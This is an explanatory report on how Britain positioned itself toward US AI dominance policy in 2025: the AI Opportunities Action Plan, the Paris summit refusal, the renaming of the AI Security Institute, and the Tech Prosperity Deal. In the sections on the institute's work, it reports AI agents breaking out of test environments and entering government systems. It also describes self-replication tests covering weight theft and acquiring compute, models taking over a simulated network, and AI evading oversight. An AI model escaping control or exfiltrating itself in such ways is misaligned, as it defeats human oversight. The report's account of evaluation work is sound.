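# How the UK positioned itself toward US AI dominance policy in 2025

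## US AI dominance policy and Britain's AI plan of January 2025

In January 2025 Donald Trump returned to the American presidency and made dominance in artificial intelligence (AI) an official aim of the United States. His administration pursued it through light regulation, rapid infrastructure building and exports of American AI. Britain had its own AI industry but bought most of its advanced AI from American companies. Keir Starmer's Labour government, in office since July 2024, was counting on AI for economic growth. In response to the US policy, it had to decide how much American technology and money to accept, how much American policy to adopt, and what Britain should still be able to do on its own.

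The main events of 2025 were these:

- **13 January:** The British government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan (the Action Plan).
- **23 January:** Trump, three days into his term, signed an executive order on American AI dominance.
- **February:** Britain refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. It also renamed its AI Safety Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models, the AI Security Institute.
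- **May:** London and Washington announced the Economic Prosperity Deal, a wider trade framework.
- **23 July:** The White House published the US AI Action Plan, and Trump signed an order on exporting American AI.
- **18 September:** The two governments signed the Tech Prosperity Deal, a non-binding memorandum on AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology.
- **December:** Washington paused the Tech Prosperity Deal.

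### What Washington asked of its allies

In the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), Trump made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan. He also told officials to review every measure that agencies had taken under Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, and to suspend or rescind any that hindered this policy. The order does not mention allies.

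The US AI Action Plan came six months after Britain's plan. The White House's summary, *America's AI Action Plan*, has three pillars: domestic innovation, domestic infrastructure and international policy. According to the full text, archived in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the United States should export its full stack (chips, data centres and AI models offered as one package) to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". The policy is partly defensive, based on the reasoning that countries that cannot get American AI will turn to rivals. GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), an analysis from a Berlin think tank, points out that the only rival really meant is China.

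Under America's AI Action Plan, allies that join the alliance should adopt American export controls and should not "backfill", meaning sell what American firms may not. The plan recommends using secondary tariffs against allies that backfill, along with the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American controls to goods that foreign firms make with American technology. It also calls for allies to stop adversaries from supplying allied defence industries. American diplomats are to argue against "burdensome regulations" in bodies such as the United Nations and the G7, as Vice-President JD Vance had already done in Paris in February.

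The White House's *Executive Order 14320* (2025), issued the same day, sets up a programme to export American AI. Groups of companies propose packages that include chips, cloud services, data pipelines, models, security measures and applications in fields such as health care. Each proposal must name its target countries and explain who will build, own and operate the data centres. The US government can support the selected proposals with loans, guarantees, equity stakes and political risk insurance. The secretary of state is also to support "pro innovation" regulation in partner countries and analyse foreign rules that make American products less competitive. Neither order names Britain, but Axios' *How Trump's planned AI exports program works* (2025) cited the pact Britain signed in September as an example of the country partnerships involved.

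In CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), a commentary by researchers at the Center for a New American Security in Washington, Janet Egan argued that full-stack AI exports would draw other countries closer to the American technology ecosystem and give them less reason to build sovereign AI from scratch. Egan saw this as a benefit. Vivek Chilukuri, a colleague, was more worried about how the policy would sound abroad, and thought talk of "dominance" was at odds with asking allies to build on American technology. Foreign governments were already anxious about depending on American cloud providers, and feared that Washington would use its digital leverage as it had used its leverage in trade.

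Trump had given the Commerce Department 90 days to set up the programme, but companies could not submit packages until 1 April 2026, when the department published *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026). The department's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) reports that it had 78 applications when the call closed, and in August GPPi still placed the programme in its "inception phase". No export package was on offer in 2025, so Britain was reacting throughout the year to stated American aims and to bilateral talks.

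### A plan older than the policy

Peter Kyle, the science secretary, commissioned the Action Plan on 26 July 2024, more than three months before the American election. The dates therefore do not support reading it as Britain's reply to Trump, although it was published a week before his inauguration. According to the UK government's *AI expert to lead Action Plan to ensure UK reaps the benefits*, Kyle gave the work to Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur who chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public research funder, and asked him to deliver recommendations in September. Sifted reports that Clifford delivered them that month.

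The UK government's response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), published on the same day as the plan, suggests that ministers were not trying to please the incoming Trump administration. They promised to consult on a law to address the critical risks of the most powerful models, and said they intended to make AISI a statutory body. Expectations of Trump could still have influenced the final draft of the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), because editing continued after the US election. One footnote cites a document that the drafters consulted on 3 December 2024, a month after the vote.

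The plan responds to the American lead in AI, regardless of who held the White House. Kyle's foreword warns of Britain falling behind the United States and China. Some of Clifford's advice also happened to suit the Trump administration. He called Britain's "pro-innovation approach to regulation" a strength and urged ministers to preserve it.

Clifford set three goals. Britain should invest in the foundations of AI (computing power, data, skills and regulation), push AI into use across public services and business, and become "an AI maker, not an AI taker", with national champions in critical parts of the industry. Of his 50 recommendations, 30 concern foundations, 19 concern adoption, and only the last concerns making frontier AI in Britain.

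Starmer's office announced in the UK government's *Prime Minister sets out blueprint to turbocharge AI* (2025) that it would take forward all 50 of the plan's recommendations, but in the detailed response ministers fully agreed with only 47. They partly agreed with two, on a copyright-cleared set of British media for training AI and on visas for graduates of top foreign AI universities. They sent one, on copyright law and text and data mining, to consultation.

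### Sovereign compute and data centres on British soil

Much of the plan depends on compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. Clifford classifies it by who controls it and where it is. Sovereign compute is capacity that the public sector owns or can allocate, so the state can direct it to its own priorities, including critical services "in times of market disruption". Domestic compute is capacity in Britain that private companies own and run. International compute is capacity abroad that Britain can use through agreements with friendly countries.

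The first two are easy to confuse. A private data centre in Wales brings construction work, some permanent jobs and perhaps local expertise, but it does not by itself give ministers any right to decide whose work runs on the machines. Clifford thought Britain needed both kinds of compute, and expected sovereign compute to be "almost certainly" the smallest part of the total.

The government did not always keep to Clifford's definition of sovereign compute. Its launch announcement said that Nscale, a British start-up, would build the country's largest "sovereign AI data centre" at Loughton in Essex. Under Clifford's definition the site would count as domestic compute, because Nscale is a private company and ministers mentioned no public right to allocate the site's capacity.

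The plan's best-known number applies only to the sovereign part. Clifford asked the government to expand the AI Research Resource, a group of public supercomputers for researchers and smaller firms, at least twentyfold by 2030, and ministers agreed. Clifford assumed that by 2030 each pound spent on AI chips would buy eight times as much computing, so at 2030 prices twenty times the capacity would cost only about two and a half times the original outlay on chips.

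The twentyfold expansion of public computing capacity is also smaller than it sounds. Clifford assumed that compute requirements would keep growing fourfold a year, or roughly a thousandfold over five years. Elsewhere in the plan he noted that developers trained the frontier models of 2024 with 10,000 times the computing power of those of 2019, and he expected similar growth by 2029. The expansion would let academics and start-ups train useful models, which was its stated purpose. Clifford described it as a need to "run to stand still", but by either of his figures public machines would fall steadily further behind those of the leading companies.

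### Growth zones and whose money

The main instrument for domestic compute is the AI Growth Zone, an area where data-centre developers get faster planning decisions and better access to power. The government chose Culham in Oxfordshire, headquarters of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, as the first zone. It would look for a private partner to build a data centre there, starting at 100 megawatts with plans to reach 500. The zones are meant mainly to attract private builders, but ministers hoped the Culham pilot would also provide some dedicated public capacity, so a zone can in principle produce a little sovereign compute.

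In the plan, Clifford wants national capability but also describes Britain as "a medium-sized country with a tight fiscal situation" that must "crowd in" capital from elsewhere. The companies best able to supply that capital in 2025 were largely American.

At the plan's launch, the government announced £14 billion of investment from three companies, roughly 85% of it American. Vantage Data Centers, which Sifted identifies as American, accounted for more than £12 billion. Nscale pledged $2.5 billion (about £2 billion). Kyndryl, an American IT services company, offered up to 1,000 jobs in Liverpool but did not state a sum.

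Two days later, the UK government's *UK AI sector attracts £200 million a day in private investment* stated in its notes that part of Vantage's investment depended on planning permission and agreed connection timelines. Of the 11,500 jobs Vantage promised, about 10,000 were construction jobs spread over a decade. Ministers also cited £25 billion of earlier data-centre investment but did not break it down by nationality.

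### What "maker" means

Starmer explained the slogan most plainly in his foreword to the government response. He wrote that some countries would make AI breakthroughs and export them, while others would have to buy them, and that Britain would be among the exporters. Trump's export order, issued six months later, makes much the same division but treats Britain as a buyer.

Clifford's single recommendation for getting there was a new unit, UK Sovereign AI, with a mandate to maximise Britain's stake in frontier AI. He did not expect the market alone to fund a challenger to the leading firms, at least in the next two to three years. His models were Japan's MITI, the ministry that steered the country's post-war industry, and Singapore's Economic Development Board in the 1960s. The unit would invest in companies, enter joint ventures, find sites for compute, open up valuable public data and help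 bring in talent. In return, Britain would get a share of the profits and some influence over how companies govern frontier AI.

The plan's weak point is what counts as British. Clifford lists DeepMind among the "local AI winners", although Google has owned it since 2014. He would also let the unit partner with companies "already at the frontier", most of which were American, and he wanted Britain to be "the best state partner to those building frontier AI". If this is read generously to foreign firms, Britain counts as a maker whenever a foreign company's laboratory does important work in London. That may well be worth having, since it brings skills and perhaps influence, but it doesn't give Britain a company that could carry on if American suppliers withdrew. The plan never quite chooses between hosting foreign laboratories and owning such a company.

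The government's first response also promised less than Clifford had proposed. Ministers agreed to create a "new function" and listed what it would do with growth zones, data, talent and security contacts. Their list left out direct investment, the first item in Clifford's proposed offer to companies, though the government provided money later.

### Delivery after one year

The UK government published its progress report, *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On* (2026), on 29 January 2026. The table combines the report's main figures with those in the government's infographic on the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), published the same day.

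| Commitment of January 2025 | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|
| 50 recommendations | 38 met, by the government's count |
| Sovereign compute up at least twentyfold by 2030 | £2 billion committed; 21 exaFLOPs of AI compute, against a target of 420 |
| AI Growth Zones, starting at Culham | Five zones designated; £28.2 billion of investment attributed to them |
| A sovereign AI unit | First grants made; up to £500 million available, with the next phase due in April 2026 |

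Computing capacity rose from 2 to 21 exaFLOPs between 2024 and 2025 (an exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations a second). The increase came mainly from Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol that was well under way before the plan; ministers were already promising researchers access to it in January 2025. The 2030 target is twenty times the 2025 level, so nearly all of the promised expansion was still to come. The next steps were a sixfold increase in supercomputer capacity at Cambridge by spring 2026 and up to £250 million for cloud capacity.

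The government had designated growth zones in Oxfordshire, North Wales, South Wales, the North East of England and Lanarkshire, but said it still had to move "from designation to delivery". Its broader total of £68 billion also includes pledges made over the year. American companies promised £31 billion that year alongside the Tech Prosperity Deal.

The score for the 38 actions measures whether the government kept its commitments, and in January 2025 it had often committed only to explore an option, scope a service or publish an update. On AI safety, ministers reported £240 million for AISI and tests of 30 frontier models, but gave no sign of the promised law. The headline verdict of City AM's *‘Ambition and delivery are not aligned’* (2026) seems fair for the data centres, but less so for public compute, which had received both money and machines.

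Ministers had also become less ambitious by then. Starmer had introduced the Action Plan as a way to make Britain "an AI superpower". In the week of the progress report, his technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said of data centres that "we shouldn't try to outrun the US or China", according to The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?*.

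## The Paris summit refusal and the renaming of the AI Safety Institute

Within five weeks of publishing the Action Plan, the British government made two decisions that many commentators saw as a move towards the US position. On 11 February 2025, Britain and the United States both refused to sign the closing declaration of the AI Action Summit in Paris. On 14 February, Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. By the end of the month, newspapers were also reporting that ministers had delayed the law on powerful AI models that they had promised in January.

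### What the declaration contained

France and India chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris, the third in a series that Rishi Sunak had started as prime minister at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) set out six priorities for its signatories: widening access to AI; making it "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy"; encouraging innovation while avoiding market concentration; steering AI's effects on work; making it environmentally sustainable; and coordinating its international governance.

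Little of this would have constrained a government, because the signatories set no deadlines and accepted no legal duties. The concrete projects were modest: a platform for public-interest AI with nine founding countries, an observatory with the International Energy Agency on AI's energy use, and a network of observatories on jobs.

The copy that the Prime Minister of Canada published lists 60 signatories: 57 countries, the Vatican, the European Union and the African Union Commission. The countries include China, Japan and Germany, as well as Australia, Canada and New Zealand, which belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance with Britain and the United States. Close US allies could evidently sign without much fear of the consequences.

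Vance addressed the summit on the day the declaration came out. In *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. His four points were that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard" and the United States the partner of choice, that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off, that AI must stay free of "ideological bias" and censorship, and that the administration would make sure AI created jobs for American workers. He invited other countries to copy the American approach to regulation but warned them against "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, which he said America "cannot and will not accept".

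He also warned governments about China, without naming it. As Hallam (2025) reported in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, Vance said that taking cheap technology from authoritarian states meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". After Vance had left, Emmanuel Macron, the French president, replied in his closing address that AI needed rules if people were to trust it.

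### Why Britain refused

Downing Street said it did not sign because the declaration lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal well enough with the harder questions about national security. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* adds that the government "agreed with much" of the text and had signed other agreements at the summit, including on sustainability and cybersecurity. Officials denied following Washington. "This isn't about the US. This is about our own national interest," a spokesman said, according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025).

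The text of the Paris declaration supports the complaint about security. It covers trust and safety in one short paragraph, which names only one specific risk, to "information integrity". The declaration Britain secured at Bletchley in 2023 named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of particular concern and raised the problem of controlling advanced AI. On governance, the Paris declaration mostly notes work under way elsewhere and reaffirms plans for a UN dialogue and scientific panel. A footnote limits the declaration to civil uses of AI, but the two earlier summits, which Britain hosted or co-hosted, had the same limit, so it is unlikely to be why Britain refused to sign.

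If this was the real reason, Britain's objection was close to the opposite of America's. The Law Gazette wrote that the two countries refused "apparently for contrary reasons" and that London seemed to find the text "too wishy-washy". The United States published no reasons, but Vance's speech suggests that it thought the text involved too much regulation, and LBC mentioned reports that American officials disliked the words "sustainable and inclusive AI".

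The official reason doesn't explain why a weak text was worth refusing. Britain could have signed and said publicly that it wanted more on security. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what in the declaration the government disagreed with. The government was no more specific five months later, when Baroness Twycross (2025), a junior minister, repeated the February explanation almost word for word in a letter to a fellow peer on 24 July. The letter shows that the government kept to its explanation, but isn't independent evidence for it.

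The suspicion that Britain was following the United States rests partly on timing, since both governments refused to sign on the same day, hours after Vance's warning. In the University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas attributed Britain's refusal both to "strategic alignment with the US" and to an existing preference for lighter regulation than the EU's. Clifford had praised that preference in the Action Plan before Trump took office.

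Better evidence of American influence on the promised AI law came later in February. According to City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays*, three Labour sources said that ministers had delayed the bill until the summer at the earliest, were reconsidering it in light of the American stance, and did not want to discourage investment, particularly from American technology firms. Several outlets ran the story, but TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill to Appease Trump* and the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) both trace it to *The Guardian*, so it amounts to one report from anonymous sources. The report does not directly concern the Paris summit, but it makes the denial harder to accept at face value because it describes ministers adjusting AI policy to Washington in the same month.

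Those reports also fit a more commercial explanation, that Britain wanted freedom to pursue growth and good terms with its largest technology supplier. Trump had just decided to put tariffs on steel and aluminium, and the BBC understood that Britain would not immediately retaliate. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, cautiously welcomed the refusal because it kept open "opportunities to work closely with our US partners". UKAI also worried about reconciling environmental promises with the industry's need for energy, but that can hardly have been the government's objection, since it signed a separate text on sustainability. The evidence for this commercial explanation is circumstantial. No minister linked the refusal to trade talks, and the declaration would not have stopped Britain from building data centres.

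These motives are compatible. The security complaint was probably sincere, given how thin the text is and what Kyle did three days later. But Britain agreed with much of the declaration, and signing it would have done the government no harm at home. Britain most likely let the objection decide the matter because signing would have put it at odds with Washington at an awkward moment. This is an inference from the circumstances, and no published document confirms it.

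### The AI bill

In the King's Speech of July 2024, which sets out a government's legislative plans, Labour had promised to seek "appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models, as BusinessCloud reported, but had not announced a bill. The planned bill was narrow. It would have required companies to submit their models to AISI for testing, which was then voluntary. The motives for delaying the bill are less well documented than its later history, but Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* reports that fear of an American backlash had delayed it repeatedly.

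The government responded to the February reports by saying it was still committed to legislation and would hold a consultation, according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2025). Kyle then dropped the narrow bill for a wider one that would also cover copyright. Board Stewardship's *UK Delays AI Rules In Favour Of Comprehensive Legislation* said the wider bill was likely to arrive after May 2026. The delay was partly due to artists' anger over the use of their work to train AI, not only to American pressure. In July 2025, Twycross still wrote of a clear ambition to legislate, but added that any law must fit "a broader global approach to AI security".

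The next King's Speech, on 13 May 2026, contained no AI bill, as Jones (2026) noted for the privacy association IAPP. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) found AI provisions in other bills, including one that would let companies test new products in controlled conditions.

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister later in 2026, and his government has sent mixed signals. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Narayan argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the infrastructure to build it and copyright law made training a frontier model illegal. A lawyer quoted by Breese thought this overstated the law, because a developer that trains on unlicensed material risks being sued but is not forbidden to train.

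In mid-October ministers took a less direct approach by tabling an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a measure to protect essential services. The opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) says the amendment would let the government inspect AI developers anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those that refused. A developer could come under the bill if, for example, an energy company used its model.

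Yet on 6 December 2026 Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a law to slow or regulate frontier AI. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, reports that he also opposed legally requiring tests before release. His main worry was that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models as a result. In February 2025 anonymous sources had said that American reactions were holding up the bill. Reynolds gave a closely related reason on television, but his concern was how the companies might respond rather than how Trump might.

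### From safety to security

Sunak's Conservative government set up AISI in 2023 to study the dangers of advanced AI. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) lists chemical and biological weapons and humans losing control of a superintelligent system among its first concerns. AISI also had a smaller programme on harms to society, such as misinformation and bias, and had invited researchers to apply for grants on those subjects.

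Kyle announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference. The UK government's accompanying press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, states that AISI's new focus is serious risks "with security implications": weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It adds that AISI "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, and AI-generated images of child abuse would be one of its first subjects. AISI would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the research arm of the Ministry of Defence.

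Kyle said in the same release that AISI's work "won't change". He went further ten days later in *AI Security Institute* (2025), a written statement to Parliament, saying the name better reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". This is true of weapons and cyber-attacks, and Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, also said its focus had been on security from the start. It is less true of bias, which AISI had offered money to research. The renaming removed that small part of AISI's original job and added crime.

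The renaming also looks most like an attempt to please Washington in its exclusion of bias and free speech. Vance had complained in Paris of ideological bias and censorship, and three days later Kyle said in Munich that AISI's scientists were not deciding "what counts as bias or discrimination". In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he also reassured companies that AISI's testing was "not a barrier to market access". The AI bill would have made that testing compulsory.

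But other parts of the speech were less accommodating. Kyle praised American companies for taking security risks seriously, then told AISI to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed". He also called losing control of advanced AI "catastrophic". A few days earlier, in *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*, Vance had mocked "hand-wringing about safety".

On 3 June 2025, almost four months after Britain renamed its institute, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the American AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He accused earlier officials of using national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. CAISI still had much in common with the British institute. It kept its voluntary agreements with developers and would test models for cyber, biological and chemical risks. Britain had dropped the word "safety" first, so Kyle was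 not copying an American decision, though he may have anticipated American wishes.

CAISI differed from AISI more in its purpose than in its testing. Lutnick told it to represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology, and to help secure American dominance of international AI standards. Kyle gave AISI no such commercial task. The name he chose for AISI covered a narrower set of dangers than before, while the name Lutnick chose for CAISI referred to standards and innovation instead of danger. The two bodies kept working together, and the Tech Prosperity Deal in September included a commitment to continue.

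### The objections

The fact-checking organisation Full Fact objected to the Paris refusal. In *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025), Andrew Dudfield, its head of AI, said that Britain risked its reputation as a leader in trustworthy AI and was leaving decisions about AI-generated misinformation to technology companies. When reporters asked about upsetting France, Downing Street said that Britain had always wanted safety "baked into AI from the outset". This does not address Dudfield's point about misinformation, the one specific risk the declaration named, but signing would not have given Britain any new rules on it either.

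Birtwistle objected to the renaming on the grounds that AI systems can amplify social and political biases, with discriminatory results, and that nobody now seemed responsible for the harms AISI had dropped. Kyle responded in a letter of 24 February 2025 to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee. He wrote that his department was addressing bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of remedies for discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance, or methods for checking that organisations adopt AI safely. The government was therefore still supporting work on bias, but Kyle did not say which public body would examine the most powerful models for it.

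The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of the industry, worried instead that AISI would handle security itself badly. Heidy Khlaaf, its chief AI scientist, warned against "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" that would clear AI systems for military use before they were ready, and said that evaluators must be insulated from partnerships with industry. Kyle, by contrast, described AISI's work as "rooted in the strength" of its relations with the leading companies, and announced an agreement with one of them, Anthropic, on the same day. He argued that AISI could not test the companies' models without their cooperation. That is correct as long as no law gives AISI access, but it does not answer Khlaaf's concern about independence.

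### AISI's work after the renaming

Meyer made the broadest charge, that AISI no longer appeared to be concerned with AI "running amok". This was an easy conclusion to draw from the press release, which does not mention loss of control. Kyle's speech does mention it, and AISI's later work was consistent with the speech.

AISI continued to fund work on AI safety after it was renamed. In April 2025 it published *RepliBench*, a set of tests of whether an AI model could spread without human help. The tasks include obtaining money and computing power, stealing the files that contain a trained model, and keeping a copy running elsewhere. AISI concluded that the five models it tested were not yet a credible threat, although they completed many of the individual steps. In July it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on making AI systems act as people intend.

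On 18 December 2025 AISI issued its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives the main figures in *英国将加强网络防御，AI国务大臣呼吁人工智能企业加大安全保障力度* (2026). Models completed about half of apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2025, up from less than 9% in 2023, and one completed an expert-level task for the first time. The length of some cyber tasks that models could do unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. Safeguards had also improved. AISI's testers now took hours instead of minutes to find a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets round a model's protections across many requests.

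Loss of control became a more prominent concern in 2026, after AI agents broke out of test environments and entered government systems. In October, Narayan told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) that AISI had more than 100 technical specialists and was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The institute was also helping to plan the government's response to agents that cause serious harm. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) lists AI systems that evade human oversight among the dangers ministers wanted the cyber bill to cover.

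On 1 December AISI reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed. Conditions favoured the models because their safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. Even so, an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. AISI, the government's testing body, said the result supported the American company's own rating of the two models' cyber abilities as "Critical", the most serious interpretation.

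The charge that Britain dropped AI safety is therefore wrong about catastrophic risks and largely right about harms such as bias. AISI's more serious weakness is that it cannot require companies to show it their models. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, praises AISI's expertise but points out that it is not a regulator. Companies cooperate voluntarily, so there is no guarantee that AISI will see models before release or that companies will act when its assessment differs from theirs. Narayan told Parliament in October that ministers had spent weeks working with the companies and the US government "to retain access" to unreleased models. Constantin cites a report in *The Guardian* that officials feared in December that AISI could lose that access if the government created a regulator.

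## The Tech Prosperity Deal: terms, investment and suspension

Starmer and Trump signed the Tech Prosperity Deal on 18 September 2025 at Chequers, the prime minister's country house, making cooperation between AISI and CAISI part of a larger bargain. The two governments had tied the deal to an unfinished trade agreement covering beef, cars and steel. Within three months the US government stopped work on the deal, citing that link.

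### The trade agreement underneath

London and Washington announced the Economic Prosperity Deal on 8 May 2025. The White House's *General Terms for the United States of America and the United Kingdom* (2025) sets out specific exchanges. Britain would admit 13,000 tonnes of American beef and 1.4 billion litres of American ethanol without tariffs. The United States would give British beef a quota of the same size and charge a 10% tariff on the first 100,000 British cars each year. Washington also promised a quota for British steel and aluminium at normal tariff rates if Britain met American requirements on supply chains and the ownership of plants.

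Much of the rest was a promise to keep negotiating on access for farm products, recognition of each other's product testing, and "an ambitious set of digital trade provisions". The governments also mentioned continuing talks on a technology partnership, and those talks led to the September deal. None of this was legally binding, and either side could end the arrangement by written notice.

Britain refused to concede two points that later caused trouble. The General Terms confirm that imported food must meet the importing country's standards, so Britain had not agreed to accept American food rules. Britain also kept its Digital Services Tax, which takes 2% of the UK revenues of search engines, social media services and online marketplaces. The tax applies only to firms with more than £500 million in global revenue and £25 million from UK users (Kirkwood, 2026, *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes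 the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*).

The tax had been a possible concession in the spring. Britain introduced it in 2020 as a stopgap until countries agreed to reform international taxation, according to Chatham House's *Putting the Digital Services Tax on the table in US negotiations* (2025), but they never did. In June 2025 Canada scrapped its own digital tax to restart trade talks with Trump. Britain did not follow, and changing the tax had not been up for negotiation for some time, according to a source in Bloomberg Government's *UK Stands by Digital Tax After Canada Bows to Trump Pressure* (2025). In May, the Office of the US Trade Representative's *Fact Sheet* had already called the tax "discriminatory" and said Britain should remove it promptly.

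### AI in the memorandum

Nearly every item in the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*, which Starmer and Trump signed, is something the governments "intend" to do. On AI, they planned joint research programmes between their science agencies, particularly in biotechnology, cancer, rare diseases and fusion energy. NASA and the UK Space Agency would develop AI models for missions to the Moon and Mars.

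Researchers would also share compute through public schemes such as Britain's AI Research Resource and its American equivalent. They would apply through the existing review processes, so the clause could widen access to public machines but did not commit either government to providing new ones.

The governments also agreed to advance "pro-innovation AI policy frameworks", a phrase they did not define. Clifford's Action Plan and Trump's July export order had used similar language, so Britain was accepting words it already used at home. The clause did not forbid a British AI law, and the memorandum left cooperation subject to national legislation. But American officials could quote the clause against such a law if they thought it too burdensome.

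The export clause is closer to American policy. The two countries would promote American and British exports of the "full stack" of AI, which was the aim of the programme Trump had ordered in July. The wording treats the partners as equals, although Britain was less able to supply the stack. It had Arm, whose designs form part of Nvidia's chips, and data-centre firms such as Nscale, but no rival to Nvidia in AI chips.

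AISI and CAISI would work on measuring AI models and setting standards for them, study the most advanced models and exchange staff. Their "shared mission" would be "to promote secure AI innovation". The word "safety" does not appear in the AI clauses, just as it no longer appears in either institute's name, but the work described is broadly what AISI was already doing.

The AI clauses do not mention American export controls, although the White House said in its July plan that it wanted allies to adopt them. The General Terms of May contain only a loose promise to cooperate on the "effective use" of export controls.

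### How each government described the deal

*US-UK pact will boost advances in drug discovery*, published by the UK government two days before the signing, announced the deal and focused on medical treatments, cheaper energy, jobs and investment. Starmer called the deal "a generational step change in our relationship with the US", and the government said Nvidia's chips would boost Britain's status "as an AI maker". The announcement left out the clauses on full-stack exports and pro-innovation AI policy.

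The White House put those two clauses first. In its statement, *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom*, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that the United States was "exporting its world-class tech stack" and "advancing pro-innovation policies worldwide". The White House also said that the deal "refocuses" the partnership between CAISI and AISI, while the UK government spoke of advancing "the science of AI security". The American statement did not mention the company investments listed near the top of the British one.

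The two accounts are compatible, because when an American company fills a British data centre with American chips, Washington can see it as an export and London as an investment. Kratsios's description is closer to the memorandum, which has a clause on exports but doesn't mention the companies' pledges. Neither announcement mentioned that the deal depended on progress in trade talks, although the published memorandum did.

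### Section III

That condition is in section III of the memorandum, which works as follows:

1. The governments treat the Tech Prosperity Deal as building on the Economic Prosperity Deal.
2. The memorandum becomes operative "alongside substantive progress being made to formalize and implement" the Economic Prosperity Deal. Signing it was therefore not enough to start it.
3. Either government may end it by written notice. If they cannot agree on a date, it ends 180 days after the notice.
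4. The memorandum creates no legal obligations and commits neither government to spend money.

The governments did not define "substantive progress" or say who would judge it. They planned to set up a ministerial working group within six months of the memorandum becoming operative, so its first meeting could be delayed until trade talks progressed. American officials could hold up joint cancer research over a dispute about British meat rules without breaking any promise or giving the 180 days' notice needed to end the deal.

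Britain formally had the same power, and the missing steel quota gave it a grievance of its own, but in practice the condition favoured Washington. Starmer had presented the deal as a major achievement and would be embarrassed if it stalled. American companies could sell chips and build data centres in Britain whether or not the memorandum was operative, so a pause would do the United States relatively little harm.

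### Where the £31 billion came from

The best-known figure from the state visit, £31 billion of investment, is the total of company pledges that the British government announced at the same time as the memorandum, which does not include the figure. The reported pledges do not seem to match that total. *A Big, Beautiful US Investment Boost for the UK Tech Sector?*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, lists £22 billion from Microsoft, £11 billion from Nvidia and £5 billion from Google, a total of £38 billion from three companies.

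The government's own list explains the difference, because it gives no sum for Nvidia. The pledges that do have a figure add up to the official total:

| Company | Pledge | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | £22 billion | AI infrastructure and ongoing operations, over four years |
| Google | £5 billion | Capital spending, research and engineering, over two years |
| CoreWeave | £1.5 billion | Data-centre capacity and operations |
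| Salesforce | £1.4 billion | Its UK business, through 2030 |
| AI Pathfinder | Over £1 billion | AI computing capacity, starting in Northamptonshire |
| BlackRock | £500 million | Data centres for businesses |
| Scale AI | £39 million | Expansion of its London headquarters |
| **Total** | **About £31.4 billion** | |

Nvidia's £11 billion is therefore probably outside the total, most likely to avoid double counting. Nvidia planned to deploy 120,000 AI chips in Britain with partner companies, up to 60,000 of them through Nscale. Nscale was also Microsoft's partner for a supercomputer with more than 23,000 chips at Loughton. If Microsoft's £22 billion pays for those chips, adding their value again under Nvidia's name would count them twice. The government did not publish a breakdown that would settle the matter.

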